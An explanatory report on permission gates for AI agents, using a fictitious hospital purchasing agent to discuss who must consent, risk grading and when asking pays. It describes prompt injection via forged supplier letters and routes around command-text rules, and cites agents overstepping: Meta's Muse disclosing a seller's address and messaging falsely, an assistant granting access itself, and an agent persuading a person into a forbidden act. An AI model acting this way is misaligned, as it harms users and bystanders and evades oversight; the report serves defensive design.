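# Permission gates for AI agents: how consent is specified, made stricter for high-stakes actions, and tested

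## What a permission gate is

A permission gate is a check that holds back an AI agent's action until a person, an institution or a rule they set allows it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and using software tools over several steps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, similarly defines agents as large language models combined with ordinary software that calls outside tools.

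A language model only produces text. When an agent pays a bill, the model writes a request to pay it, known as a tool call, and other software reads and executes the request. The people who run the agent can put a permission gate between these two steps to check the request before the software executes it. The gate works regardless of what led the model to make the request.

A fictitious hospital hands much of its purchasing to an agent. The agent can read stock levels and patient records, because next week's operations determine what supplies the hospital will need. It can also pay suppliers, change the bank details the hospital holds for them, and propose changes to medication orders, for example when a drug runs short and the pharmacy has a substitute. All figures about the hospital in this report are invented.

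### The path of one tool call

When a $12,400 invoice from a surgical glove supplier falls due, the model writes a tool call that names the payment tool and fills in the supplier, the amount and the invoice number, but no money has moved yet.

Computer security has established names for the parts that take over at this point. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a policy decision point as the part that answers a request by evaluating the policies that apply to it, and a policy enforcement point as the part that carries out that answer. A policy information point supplies the facts on which the decision depends. In the hospital, the decision point is a program that compares each call with the standing rules, which the hospital wrote in advance. The information point is the supplier register and the order book, where the program can look up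 whether the hospital knows this supplier and ordered these gloves.

Suppose the hospital has three standing rules for payments. The agent may pay a supplier on the register if the payment matches an order. Payments above $10,000 need the finance officer's approval. The agent may not pay anyone who is not on the register.

The decision point returns one of three answers: allow, ask or deny.

- On "allow", the enforcement point passes the call to the payment system, and nobody hears of it unless they read the log.
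- On "deny", it drops the call and returns a refusal to the agent, which may then try something else.
- On "ask", the call waits while an approval request, a question about this one action, goes to an approver, the person who answers it.

The glove payment is above $10,000, so the finance officer sees the supplier, the amount and the order being paid for. If she approves, the enforcement point releases the call and the transfer goes out.

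Anthropic documents the same path for Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which runs commands on a programmer's computer. In one example, the agent proposes to run a project's tests. The programmer sees a short description, the exact command and four choices. She can approve the command, approve it and stop further questions about it, approve it and hand later decisions to an automatic reviewer (a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a human), or refuse. If she gives a reason for refusing, the model receives it and the agent continues working. A refusal without a reason normally ends the agent's turn.

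The glove payment matches two of the hospital's rules, one that allows it and one that requires asking, so the outcome depends on the order in which the decision point checks them. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, however broad or narrow that rule is. In that order, the finance officer would be asked about the payment. The agent software described in Docker's *Permissions* has the same three answers but checks allow rules before ask rules, so it would send the $12,400 without asking anyone.

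Some calls are too complex for the decision point to interpret. Claude Code prompts the user to approve any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. An organization can also run its own script, called a hook, before the rules apply. A hook can deny a call, but according to Anthropic, its approval does not override a deny rule or an ask rule.

### Sandboxes, training and checks afterwards

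A permission gate is only one of several ways to stop an agent's mistake. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The company that deployed the assistant could have required explicit approval before it acted. The user could have declined to let the assistant make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent to the sale. The deployer's and the airline's remedies are both gates, one on the buyer's side of the sale and one on the seller's.

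A sandbox limits what an agent can technically do, whether or not anyone would approve the action. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish sandboxes from permission gates with two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" In Claude Code, the sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach. Those limits hold even after a prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that somebody planted in a document or web page.

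But a sandbox cannot separate correct payments from wrong ones. The hospital's agent needs access to the payment system to do its job, and that same access lets it make any wrong payment. The gate, in turn, covers only the routes where someone has placed it. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont points out that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through the commands it runs, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic likewise warns that a rule against a command matches the command's text, so the same program in another form can get past the rule. It recommends using permissions and a sandbox together.

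A sandbox can also replace some permission prompts. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking, even if the user has written a rule to ask about all commands. It still asks if the user has written a rule for a particular command, such as sending code to a shared repository.

Training and the operator's written instructions affect what an agent proposes. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving models sensible default assumptions, for instance that users would rather not have their money spent. These defaults are worth having because they reduce the number of bad calls that reach a gate, but they can't block the calls that the model still makes. Anthropic says that permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and that instructions change what the model attempts but not what the software permits. If the hospital only writes "never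 change bank details without checking with finance" into the agent's instructions, it has no gate, because a model that misreads the instruction or obeys a forged email can still make the change.

An agent with a permission gate still needs training. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that gets around a hard-coded restriction by emailing a person and persuading them to take the forbidden action. The agent is allowed to send email, so the gate doesn't stop it.

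Audit, reversal and liability are checks that apply after the agent has acted. Shavit and colleagues propose a ledger of the agent's actions for the user to review, as a lighter measure than approval. They say that actions the user only reviews later should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

People use the word "guardrail" for nearly all of this, including trained refusals, fixed rules and sandboxes. Michael and Roesner use "AI guardrail" only for a second model that looks for policy violations in the first model's output. Below, "guardrail" loosely means any restriction on an agent, and I refer to gates, sandboxes and automatic reviewers by their own names.

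### Where the idea comes from

The practice of holding a request until someone with authority allows it is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is a tutorial on how computers with many users can keep one user from reading or altering another's data. Its glossary includes a close precursor of the "ask" answer called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access. The rule is meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

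The paper is better known for its design principles, three of which apply directly to gates. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. For the hospital, this comes before any question of approval. If the agent can do its work from a list of scheduled operations, it should not be able to open whole patient records.

Under fail-safe defaults, access is denied unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user is refused and complains. If the designer lists prohibitions instead and forgets one, the access succeeds and may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a hospital that lists the payments its agent may make will hear about a missing entry within days, while one that lists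 forbidden payments may not learn of an omission until its bank reports a payment that should have been blocked.

Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. Claude Code's "yes, and don't ask again" button stores an earlier approval in this way. When a programmer presses it for a command, the software saves an allow rule that also applies to future sessions in the same project, and the rule remains after her reasons for it no longer apply.

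In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The two routes to a file in Claude Code suggest that complete mediation is still hard to achieve. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to re-examine the design.

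Smartphones brought permission questions to the general public. Before version 6.0, released in 2015, Android listed everything an app wanted at installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Run-time permissions instead asked for access to sensitive resources, such as the camera or the user's location, when the app needed them. Some of the agent systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed borrow the phone's options of "Always", "Once" and "Never". These options suit agents less well than apps, because an app draws on a short, fixed list of resources, whereas an agent has an open-ended range of actions and cannot reliably separate instructions from the data it reads.

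In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI brought the approval requirement into the discussion of language-model agents. They argued that some decisions, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, and that the user should have to authorize them first. They also proposed that agents periodically "time out" until a human has reviewed and reauthorized them. They left open which actions need approval and how to tell whether the approval is meaningful.

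### Asking too seldom and asking too often

A permission gate must require approval often enough to catch harmful actions, but not so often that people stop reading the requests. Most design problems in this field come from having to do both at once.

Suppose the hospital's agent makes 400 tool calls a day and the finance officer has to approve each one. At one minute per request, that takes six hours and forty minutes. She will pay less attention to the last hundred requests than to the first ten, a decline known as approval fatigue. Shavit and colleagues warn that a user with many decisions to approve must approve each one quickly, so the review may become a "rubber stamp". Drawing on earlier research on permissions, Michael and Roesner add that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should. Granting permissions automatically spares users the prompts, but leaves them with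 less knowledge of what the system does and less control over it.

When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found both very strict and very loose permission controls, sometimes in products from the same company. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all, and it opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking the user, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. Many users would be wrong about what that setting did, even if they were glad to skip the prompt for such a small action.

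The hospital requires the finance officer's approval only for payments above $10,000, which keeps the officer's workload small but can let fraudulent payments through. Suppose the agent receives a forged letter, apparently from the glove supplier, with a new account number, and updates the bank details. The next invoice is for $3,000. The supplier is on the register and the order matches, so the agent pays without asking for approval, and the money goes to the forger. Lowering the threshold to $1,000 would send that payment to the finance officer, along with dozens of ordinary ones that look exactly like it.

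Asking the finance officer about every change of bank details would mean perhaps two questions a week, but she also has to be able to answer them. Shavit and colleagues describe a key challenge as making sure that the person who approves an action has enough context to understand what will follow. If the request shows only the supplier's name and the words "update record", she cannot tell the forged letter from a real one.

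## Whose permission is needed, and when it is valid

A hospital's finance officer can approve a change to a supplier's bank details because the hospital has put her in charge of payments. She has no authority over patients' records, and a more detailed approval request would not give her any. The designer of a gate therefore has to settle who can permit an action before working out how to ask for permission.

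### Listing who must permit an action

A designer can start by writing down what the agent will use or change, and who will receive anything as a result. "Handle the implant order" is too vague. "Send one patient's name, operation date and scan to the maker of her hip implant" is precise enough to check against a list of people whose permission it might need:

1. The user who gave the agent the task. Does the task include this action?
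2. The owner of the resource, meaning whoever controls the money, account or data that the agent will use.
3. The institution responsible for the result. Whom has it put in charge of decisions like this one?
4. People who never use the agent but whom the action affects.

When someone uses an agent to shop with her own credit card, she is the user, the owner and the responsible party. In a hospital, these are usually different people.

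Almost every action affects somebody, so the last entry needs a limit. When the hospital buys gloves from one company, another company loses a sale, but the hospital doesn't need that company's permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* similarly notes that a patient who refuses, with full understanding, to wait in line for an organ still has no right to the next one. On its account, consent is normally required for a substantial intervention in an adult's body or "private sphere". That sphere includes a patient's record but not a competitor's hope of a sale.

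Suppose a purchasing clerk gives the hospital's agent its tasks. Under the hospital's rules, the list comes out like this:

| Action | Can the clerk permit it alone? | Who else must permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the stock of gloves | Yes | Nobody |
| Pay a $12,400 invoice | No | The finance officer |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | The finance officer, once the supplier has confirmed the new account |
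| Send a patient's record to an implant maker | No | The patient and the records officer |
| Propose a substitute drug | Yes, as a proposal | The prescribing doctor before the order changes, and the patient if her earlier consent does not cover the substitute |

The clerk can permit the stock query because the hospital owns the figures and has given her access to them, and they contain no patient information. If she asks the agent to send out a patient's record, her request shows that she wants it sent, but not that everyone whose permission is needed has agreed. The law may add to the people whose permission is needed, since it requires a person to be involved in some decisions.

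Listing permissions tool by tool can miss an action that combines two tools. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's customer records and write to its marketing software. Somebody authorized each connection, but moving customers' data between them is a new use that no customer agreed to. The hospital's agent could likewise copy details from patient records into its messages to suppliers.

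### The conditions of valid consent

Medical ethics has a detailed account of when consent is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes valid consent as informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. It also treats consent as revocable permission for a specific act.

No request for permission can contain every fact, so courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), an encyclopedia article, limits the duty to "material" risks, which a reasonable patient needs to understand in order to choose. For a change to a supplier's bank details, the material facts would include the old and new account numbers and how the request for the change reached the hospital. If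 finance departments customarily showed only the supplier's name, a permission request containing only that name would meet the first standard but fail the second.

People can receive information without understanding it. Many participants in medical trials do not understand that they may get a placebo, or that the trial is designed to produce knowledge, not necessarily to treat them. Adding facts can make this worse, because a consent form that lists every serious risk may be too long to follow.

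Consent is voluntary when nobody forces or manipulates the person into giving it. An agent that writes the request for its own action can make consent less voluntary without threatening anyone. For example, "Routine update, needed today to avoid a late fee" pushes the finance officer towards approving. How much mild steering is compatible with voluntary consent is an open question in medicine too, for instance when a doctor begins and ends a prognosis with the hopeful news. The hospital can largely avoid the problem by having ordinary software fill in the request from the tool call and the supplier register, so that the model adds no wording of its own.

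A patient under anaesthetic lacks the capacity to decide, so permission must come from a proxy or from instructions she left in advance. The hospital has to record which one applies before the agent needs an answer.

Consent is also specific, because a person agrees to an act as it is described to them. A patient who agreed to one named drug has not agreed to whatever the pharmacy has in stock, though she could have agreed more broadly to "a suitable blood thinner". Similarly, approval of one payment to the glove supplier does not cover the next payment.

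Finally, a patient may change her mind even after agreeing several times. With software, withdrawing permission has no effect until every system stops accepting it. ITPro describes credentials that remain valid for hours after someone revokes the permission behind them. During those hours, the agent acts on what Harry Varatharasan of the identity company ComplyCube calls "stale" authority.

A refusal doesn't have to meet all these conditions to be valid. Doctors may not operate on a patient who has refused, even if he refused because he misunderstood the facts. A gate can treat refusals the same way. If the finance officer rejects a payment without reading the request, the agent still doesn't have permission to make the payment, even if the hospital may pay late as a result.

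### What a click on "approve" can be

In 1982, the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates asked US physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission, consent or agreement. Beauchamp and Faden, who report the survey, conclude that most of these physicians thought of informed consent mainly as explaining things to patients.

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. An autonomous authorization is an intentional decision to let someone do something, made with substantial understanding and without control by others. An effective consent is any approval that satisfies the institution's rules. A capable fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorize a treatment without giving effective consent, because the rules require an adult. An adult who signs a form without reading it may give effective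 consent without autonomously authorizing the treatment.

A click on "approve" shows at most that someone pressed a button from the right account. The click can count as effective consent, provided the agent can't press the button itself. Whether it is also an autonomous authorization depends on what the person understood and intended, which the log doesn't record.

A patient gives consent in both senses when she reads why the hospital wants to send her scan to an implant maker, understands it and clicks "approve". If the purchasing clerk approves the $12,400 payment, her click has no effect under the hospital's rules, even if she understands the payment. If the finance officer approves her three-hundredth request of the day without reading it, she satisfies the rules but doesn't authorize anything in the first sense.

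Unlike the patient, the finance officer is also spending the hospital's money, not her own. She acts in an official role, so the hospital formally needs an effective approval from her. But it gave her the decision because it wanted her judgment, and she exercises none if she clicks "approve" without reading the request. Beauchamp and Faden argue that institutions should measure their consent rules against autonomous choice, but accept that they must also weigh efficiency and what they can fairly ask of staff.

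Some philosophers think consent is valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand what she was agreeing to, even if she didn't take it. This standard is convenient for designers, who control what a request contains but not whether anyone reads it. A hospital that sends one officer 400 requests a day would still fail to meet it, because she has no fair opportunity to understand each one.

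Also, a person may agree to every step of a process without agreeing to the whole. *TwiC or treat?* discusses trials within cohorts, where researchers tell patients in advance that they may enter unspecified future trials. It argues that participants who have consented to each intervention and each collection of data still have not autonomously authorized their part in the research. Similarly, someone who approves an agent's separate requests to open a schedule, export it, and send an email may never have considered that together these actions would disclose the schedule.

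### The seller's home address

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a sale and given the buyer Robb's home address, according to *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. When the buyer arrived late that night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about it.

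Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. But he thought the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. His choice may well have been effective consent under Meta's rules, but it was not an autonomous authorization of the disclosure, because he didn't understand that he was authorizing it. On the fair-opportunity view, whether his consent was valid would depend on how clearly the permission screen explained what "always" covered.

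According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Robb afterwards told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him. An instruction like that might not have been enough, because while selling another item, Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press. A clearer permission screen could have prevented the misunderstanding about the address, but the minimum price was already clear, and only a check outside the model could have enforced it.

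Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that users can withdraw an agent's access, but there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen. An agent may therefore need permission before it reads private data, even if it changes nothing.

The buyer had not given permission either, and he drove 30 minutes because of a false message. People who write to an agent's user also haven't given permission. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out in the Los Angeles Times story that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". Asking every correspondent would be impractical. A designer can instead limit the agent to the messages a task requires and have it ask the person concerned before sharing private information with someone new. The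 hospital could use the same limits to protect its patients, most of whom will never know that a purchasing agent exists.

### Delegation and the confused deputy

A user can pass on only the authority she has. If a clerk isn't allowed to open patient records, she can't give an agent permission to open them. Vaibhav Antil, who runs the privacy company Privado, calls this "permission inheritance" in ITPro and says that if a user can't edit a setting, her AI assistant shouldn't be able to either.

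This is difficult with an agent that serves a whole hospital, because it can both make payments and read patient records, which gives it wider powers than almost anyone who instructs it. If the clerk asks which patients are having hip operations next week, the agent can look up the answer, and the record system receives a request from an account authorized to read it.

Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, a name that goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The deputy is a trusted program that someone leads to use its powers for the wrong party. That person need not be an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an AI office assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day,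 the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

Permission inheritance would stop the clerk from getting patient names through the agent, because the record system would check her authority as well as the agent's. It would not stop the forged letter from the glove supplier. If the agent is working for the finance officer when it reads the letter, it inherits her power to change bank details and uses it for the forger.

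Vuppala proposes delegating a task instead of a role. The user confirms one action on one resource, the software records exactly that, and the authority expires if nobody uses it. If the finance officer has asked the agent to pay Tuesday's invoices, the agent has no authority to edit an account number, even if a letter contains instructions to do so. Vuppala would also have the software check, just before it grants access, that the requester is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the resource. Existing technical standards provide ways to record both the user and the agent and to describe a single permitted action. The organization still has to decide what a user may delegate.

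### Too many decisions

Narrow permissions require people to make more decisions, possibly more than they can manage. The legal scholar Daniel Solove made this objection to privacy law in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). The law gives people rights over their data, leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use, and then treats nearly any use they consent to as legitimate. Solove calls this "privacy self-management" and argues that it gives people no meaningful control.

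In his later article *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove writes that requests from thousands of organizations inundate people, and that express consent "cannot scale". Even with fewer requests, people would still decide on them one at a time, and Solove argues that privacy harms and benefits are better assessed cumulatively. For example, a patient might let one supplier have her operation date, another her implant size and a courier her address. Each disclosure looks harmless, but anyone who obtains all three knows who she is and what surgery she had. Someone else could decide for her, but Solove objects that this denies people's freedom to choose even more directly.

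One reply is to let people set standing rules. Maurice Sikkink, chief technology officer of the software company Stormly, says in ITPro that a consent popup for every intermediate step "would make agents almost pointless". He wants the agent to stay inside a clear boundary and keep a record of how it got from the request to the result. But a user who sets a standing rule has to decide before she knows what situations will arise. Robb's "always allow" was a standing rule. A rule such as "Answer questions about the keyboard, but ask me before you accept an offer or share my address" would have interrupted him perhaps twice.

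An institution can also decide on people's behalf. It can employ someone with time to review all the disclosures together, and it can forbid things that each employee would be free to do alone. Antil's example is a business that disables the connection between email and an AI model because that connection is a common route for prompt injection. But the hospital saves money when suppliers get data quickly, while the patient bears the risk, so the hospital's approval can't always replace hers.

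Duties of loyalty respond to that conflict of interest by requiring whoever runs the agent to act in the user's interest, whatever she has clicked. Doctors already have a fiduciary duty of this kind to their patients. Under such a duty, Meta could not defend the disclosure of Robb's address just by pointing to "always allow". But the duty gives little guidance on what software should do in a particular case, and loyalty to the user may not help the buyer at the door. It also doesn't settle whether a model's guess about what someone would want can count as her consent.

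The hospital could ask the patient only whether outside companies may receive her data at all, which is a decision she can manage. The records officer would then review all the suppliers' lists together and decide which details each supplier gets. If a supplier asks for something new, such as a scan instead of a measurement, the agent would have to ask for permission again.

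## Sorting actions by what is at stake

Once the hospital has settled who can permit each action, it has to decide which actions the agent should ask about. The finance officer can't review 400 tool calls a day, so most have to run without her review. To choose which ones she sees, the hospital has to estimate how much harm each action could do and compare that with the burden of asking.

### What makes an action serious

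Reversibility matters because a mistake that someone can undo wastes only the time it takes to find and fix it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades reversibility in five tiers. In the top tier, another tool undoes the action exactly. In the second, the action can be undone only while some condition holds. In the third, the agent can make up for the action at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The bottom two tiers are irreversible, either because the action uses something up or because it has an effect outside the system. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1. If the hospital can return a glove order for a 15 percent restocking fee, the order scores 0.85 at most, while a payment to a forger scores 0.

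Kang and colleagues built a gate that blocks any change scoring below 0.80 and tested it with six models on simulated tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. It rose for four of the six models on the airline tasks but fell for five on the retail tasks. The task score measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the gate may have stopped real mistakes even where the score fell. But people often want irreversible actions carried out, as when the hospital wants to pay its glove supplier $12,400 that it couldn't easily get back.

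An action can also become harder to undo over time. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held workshops with 12 specialists to classify the effects of actions in phone apps. They began with three kinds of reversibility and ended with five. Some messaging apps let the sender retract a message for only two minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships. Some effects can remain even after a successful reversal, such as a confirmation email that the recipient has already read.

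The loss from an action may be much larger than any amount in the tool call. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, and a clerk can change them back in seconds. But if the hospital pays that supplier $25,000 a month and the supplier takes two months to complain, a wrong account number costs $50,000.

It also matters who bears the loss. The specialists in the workshops added a category to the first draft for effects on people other than the user. If the hospital's agent proposes the wrong drug and a doctor accepts it, the patient is harmed, though the hospital benefits from faster ordering. The hospital should count the patient's loss in full, even if it never appears in the purchasing budget.

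Many schemes treat reading data as harmless. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, suggests in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that read-only actions run without approval as a baseline. Under that rule, the hospital's agent could open any patient's record without asking. The five-level scale in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) suits a hospital better because it puts access to sensitive data on the third level, together with lasting changes to stored data.

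Effects outside the user's environment are harder to control. A draft email stays in the user's account, where she can delete it, but once the agent sends it, someone else has a copy. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts tool calls into four tiers and puts sending an email to an outside recipient one tier above drafting it.

The last dimension is speed, meaning how soon the harm happens and how often the agent can repeat it before anyone notices. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs). An automatic reviewer blocked the command. A person killing the processes one at a time might have noticed the mistake after the first few.

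People don't always agree on these grades. When two annotators labelled the same phone actions for Zhang and colleagues, they chose the same kind of reversibility only 55.5 percent of the time. They agreed 95.0 percent of the time on overall impact, which they rated by whether they would let the agent act alone, confirm the action first, or do it themselves. Asking the hospital's staff which actions they want to confirm may therefore be easier than having them grade each dimension.

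### The same action in another setting

Programmers use the command "git push" to send code to a shared repository. This is routine when the repository is private to the team, but it can leak the company's code when the repository is public. A standing rule based only on the command's name would treat both cases alike. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs.

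*Do I Need the Cloud?* therefore grades a tool call together with its arguments, the details that the model fills in. Deleting only the files that match a narrow filter gets a lower grade than deleting everything with the same tool. In the hospital, the same tool is used to pay $90 and $90,000, so the grade should depend on the amount.

Sometimes even the full call doesn't show the danger. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, point out that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. They cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send messages out. Together, these let an attacker use prompt injection to steal private data. The hospital's agent has all three, since it reads patient records, opens letters from suppliers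 and answers them. Once it has opened a supplier's letter, every message it sends should get a higher grade.

The boundary of the user's environment also depends on the setting. The maintainers note that "external" might mean anything beyond one computer or anything beyond a company's network. An email from the agent to the hospital's own pharmacy stays inside the hospital, but if a contractor runs the pharmacy, the same email sends patient data to another company.

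### Labelling hundreds of tools

An agent may have hundreds of tools, and someone has to grade each one by its risk. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker declare whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If the maker declares nothing, the default is the riskier answer on all four points. Because a maker can be mistaken or lie, software that follows the standard must treat these labels as unreliable unless they come from a trusted source.

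*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether a model could do the labelling. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and derived three kinds of label from them. Action type records what the tool does, such as reading, deleting or spending. Data sensitivity records whether it handles sensitive data, such as health or financial data. Externality records whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. A tool that opens bank records therefore gets both a reading label and a financial data label.

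Three people labelled 120 of the tools and agreed closely, scoring .88 to .89 on scales where 1 is perfect. Yan then had the model Claude Sonnet 5 label the tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, using 20 tools to refine the instructions and the other 100 to test the model. The model's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69.0 percent of the tools, and its main action label matched for 90.0 percent. It matched on data sensitivity for 77.8 percent and on externality for 86.9 percent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary selection.

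These errors would weaken a user's rules. In a simulation in which the user forbade one type of action at a time, the labels let through 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Sending low-confidence labels to the user cut the share wrongly let through to 11 percent but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7 percent. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them got different action labels across runs.

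Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The labelling also ignores the arguments of individual calls, so pushes to private and public repositories get the same label. The hospital could let a model draft the labels and have a person check every tool that can move money or open patient records. AWS warns against letting a model make the final decision if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker could use that content to get a request marked as low-risk. Fixed rules should decide, with the model's rating as one input.

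Yan's three annotators agreed much more than the simulated reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). Turan had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, and each sorted 125 actions of a coding agent by risk. Their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. The agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because Yan used people and Turan used a model. But Yan asked what a tool does, while Turan asked how much risk is acceptable, which people can disagree about even when they have the same facts. The hospital can have its technicians record what each tool does and let its managers decide how much risk is acceptable.

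### Small actions that add up

The hospital's agent must ask the finance officer to approve payments above $10,000. But it could pay one supplier $40,000 in five payments of $8,000 without her ever seeing a request. This could happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid her, for example if the supplier sent five invoices or a forger guessed the limit. A forbidden result produced by steps that each look permitted is called a cumulative violation.

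The gate therefore needs running totals. The hospital could require approval once payments to one supplier pass $10,000 in thirty days. Because a forger could invoice under several names, it should also total payments by bank account and limit what the agent can spend in a day across all accounts. The gate should also count the patient records the agent opens, since opening one may be part of the job but opening 3,000 in a night almost certainly isn't. AWS recommends considering the frequency of requests for similar reasons.

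A grading scheme can fail to account for total cost even if it scores whole sequences of actions. Kang and colleagues give a sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0. But ten glove orders, each with a 15 percent restocking fee, score the same 0.85 as one order, although returning all ten would cost ten times as much.

### When asking pays

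*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, shows how software could choose between acting and asking. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help and used the estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask her, or go ahead.

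LookOut can do nothing, ask the user, or act. Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if she doesn't, and LookOut picks the option with the highest expected value. A question usually bothers a user who doesn't want the help less than an unwanted action would, and it only delays a user who does. LookOut therefore asks when the probability that she wants the help falls between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold it does nothing, and above the upper one it acts. The thresholds vary with the situation. If the user is deep in other work, for example, an unwanted action disturbs her more, so the upper threshold rises.

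For a permission gate, this calculation must also account for approvers who give the wrong answer. The table lists its inputs, with figures for a $40,000 payment to a supplier and a $20 refund that the hospital owes a supplier.

| Symbol | Meaning | $40,000 payment | $20 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is harmful | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| H | Loss if a harmful action goes ahead | $40,000 | $20 |
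| q | Catch rate: share of harmful actions the approver stops | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| r | Wrongful refusal rate: share of good actions the approver stops | 2% | 2% |
| B | Benefit of a good action | $50 | $5 |
| c | Cost of asking | $1 | $1 |

The catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers of coding software, so the hospital would have to measure its own finance officer's rate. The benefit B is what the hospital saves when the agent makes the payment instead of a clerk.

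If the agent acts without asking, the expected result is

(1 − p) × B − p × H.

If it asks first, some good actions and some harmful ones no longer happen, and the hospital pays for the question:

(1 − p) × (1 − r) × B − p × (1 − q) × H − c.

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that asking pays when

**p × q × H > c + (1 − p) × r × B.**

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. The right side is the burden of asking plus the value of the good actions that the approver wrongly refuses.

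For the $40,000 payment, the left side is 0.005 × 0.136 × $40,000, or $27.20, and the right side is about $2, so the hospital should have the agent ask. For the $20 refund, asking averts an expected loss of 1.4 cents and costs about $1.10, so the hospital should let the agent pay without asking. Even a perfect approver would avert only ten cents, which is less than the cost of a quick approval. Participants in Yan's user study who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each, which costs 13 cents at a wage of $60 an hour.

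Horvitz notes that designers can also set thresholds directly, and that doing so implies a set of values. Given the other figures in the table, the hospital's $10,000 limit makes sense if about one payment in 680 is harmful. If the rate is actually one in 200, the limit should be about $2,900.

The estimated chance of harm also depends on the information the gate has about the payment. Suppose one payment in 20 is fraudulent when the supplier's bank details changed in the past week. Asking about a $3,000 invoice then averts an average of $20.40 in losses, so asking is worthwhile even though the invoice is small.

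### When asking is not enough

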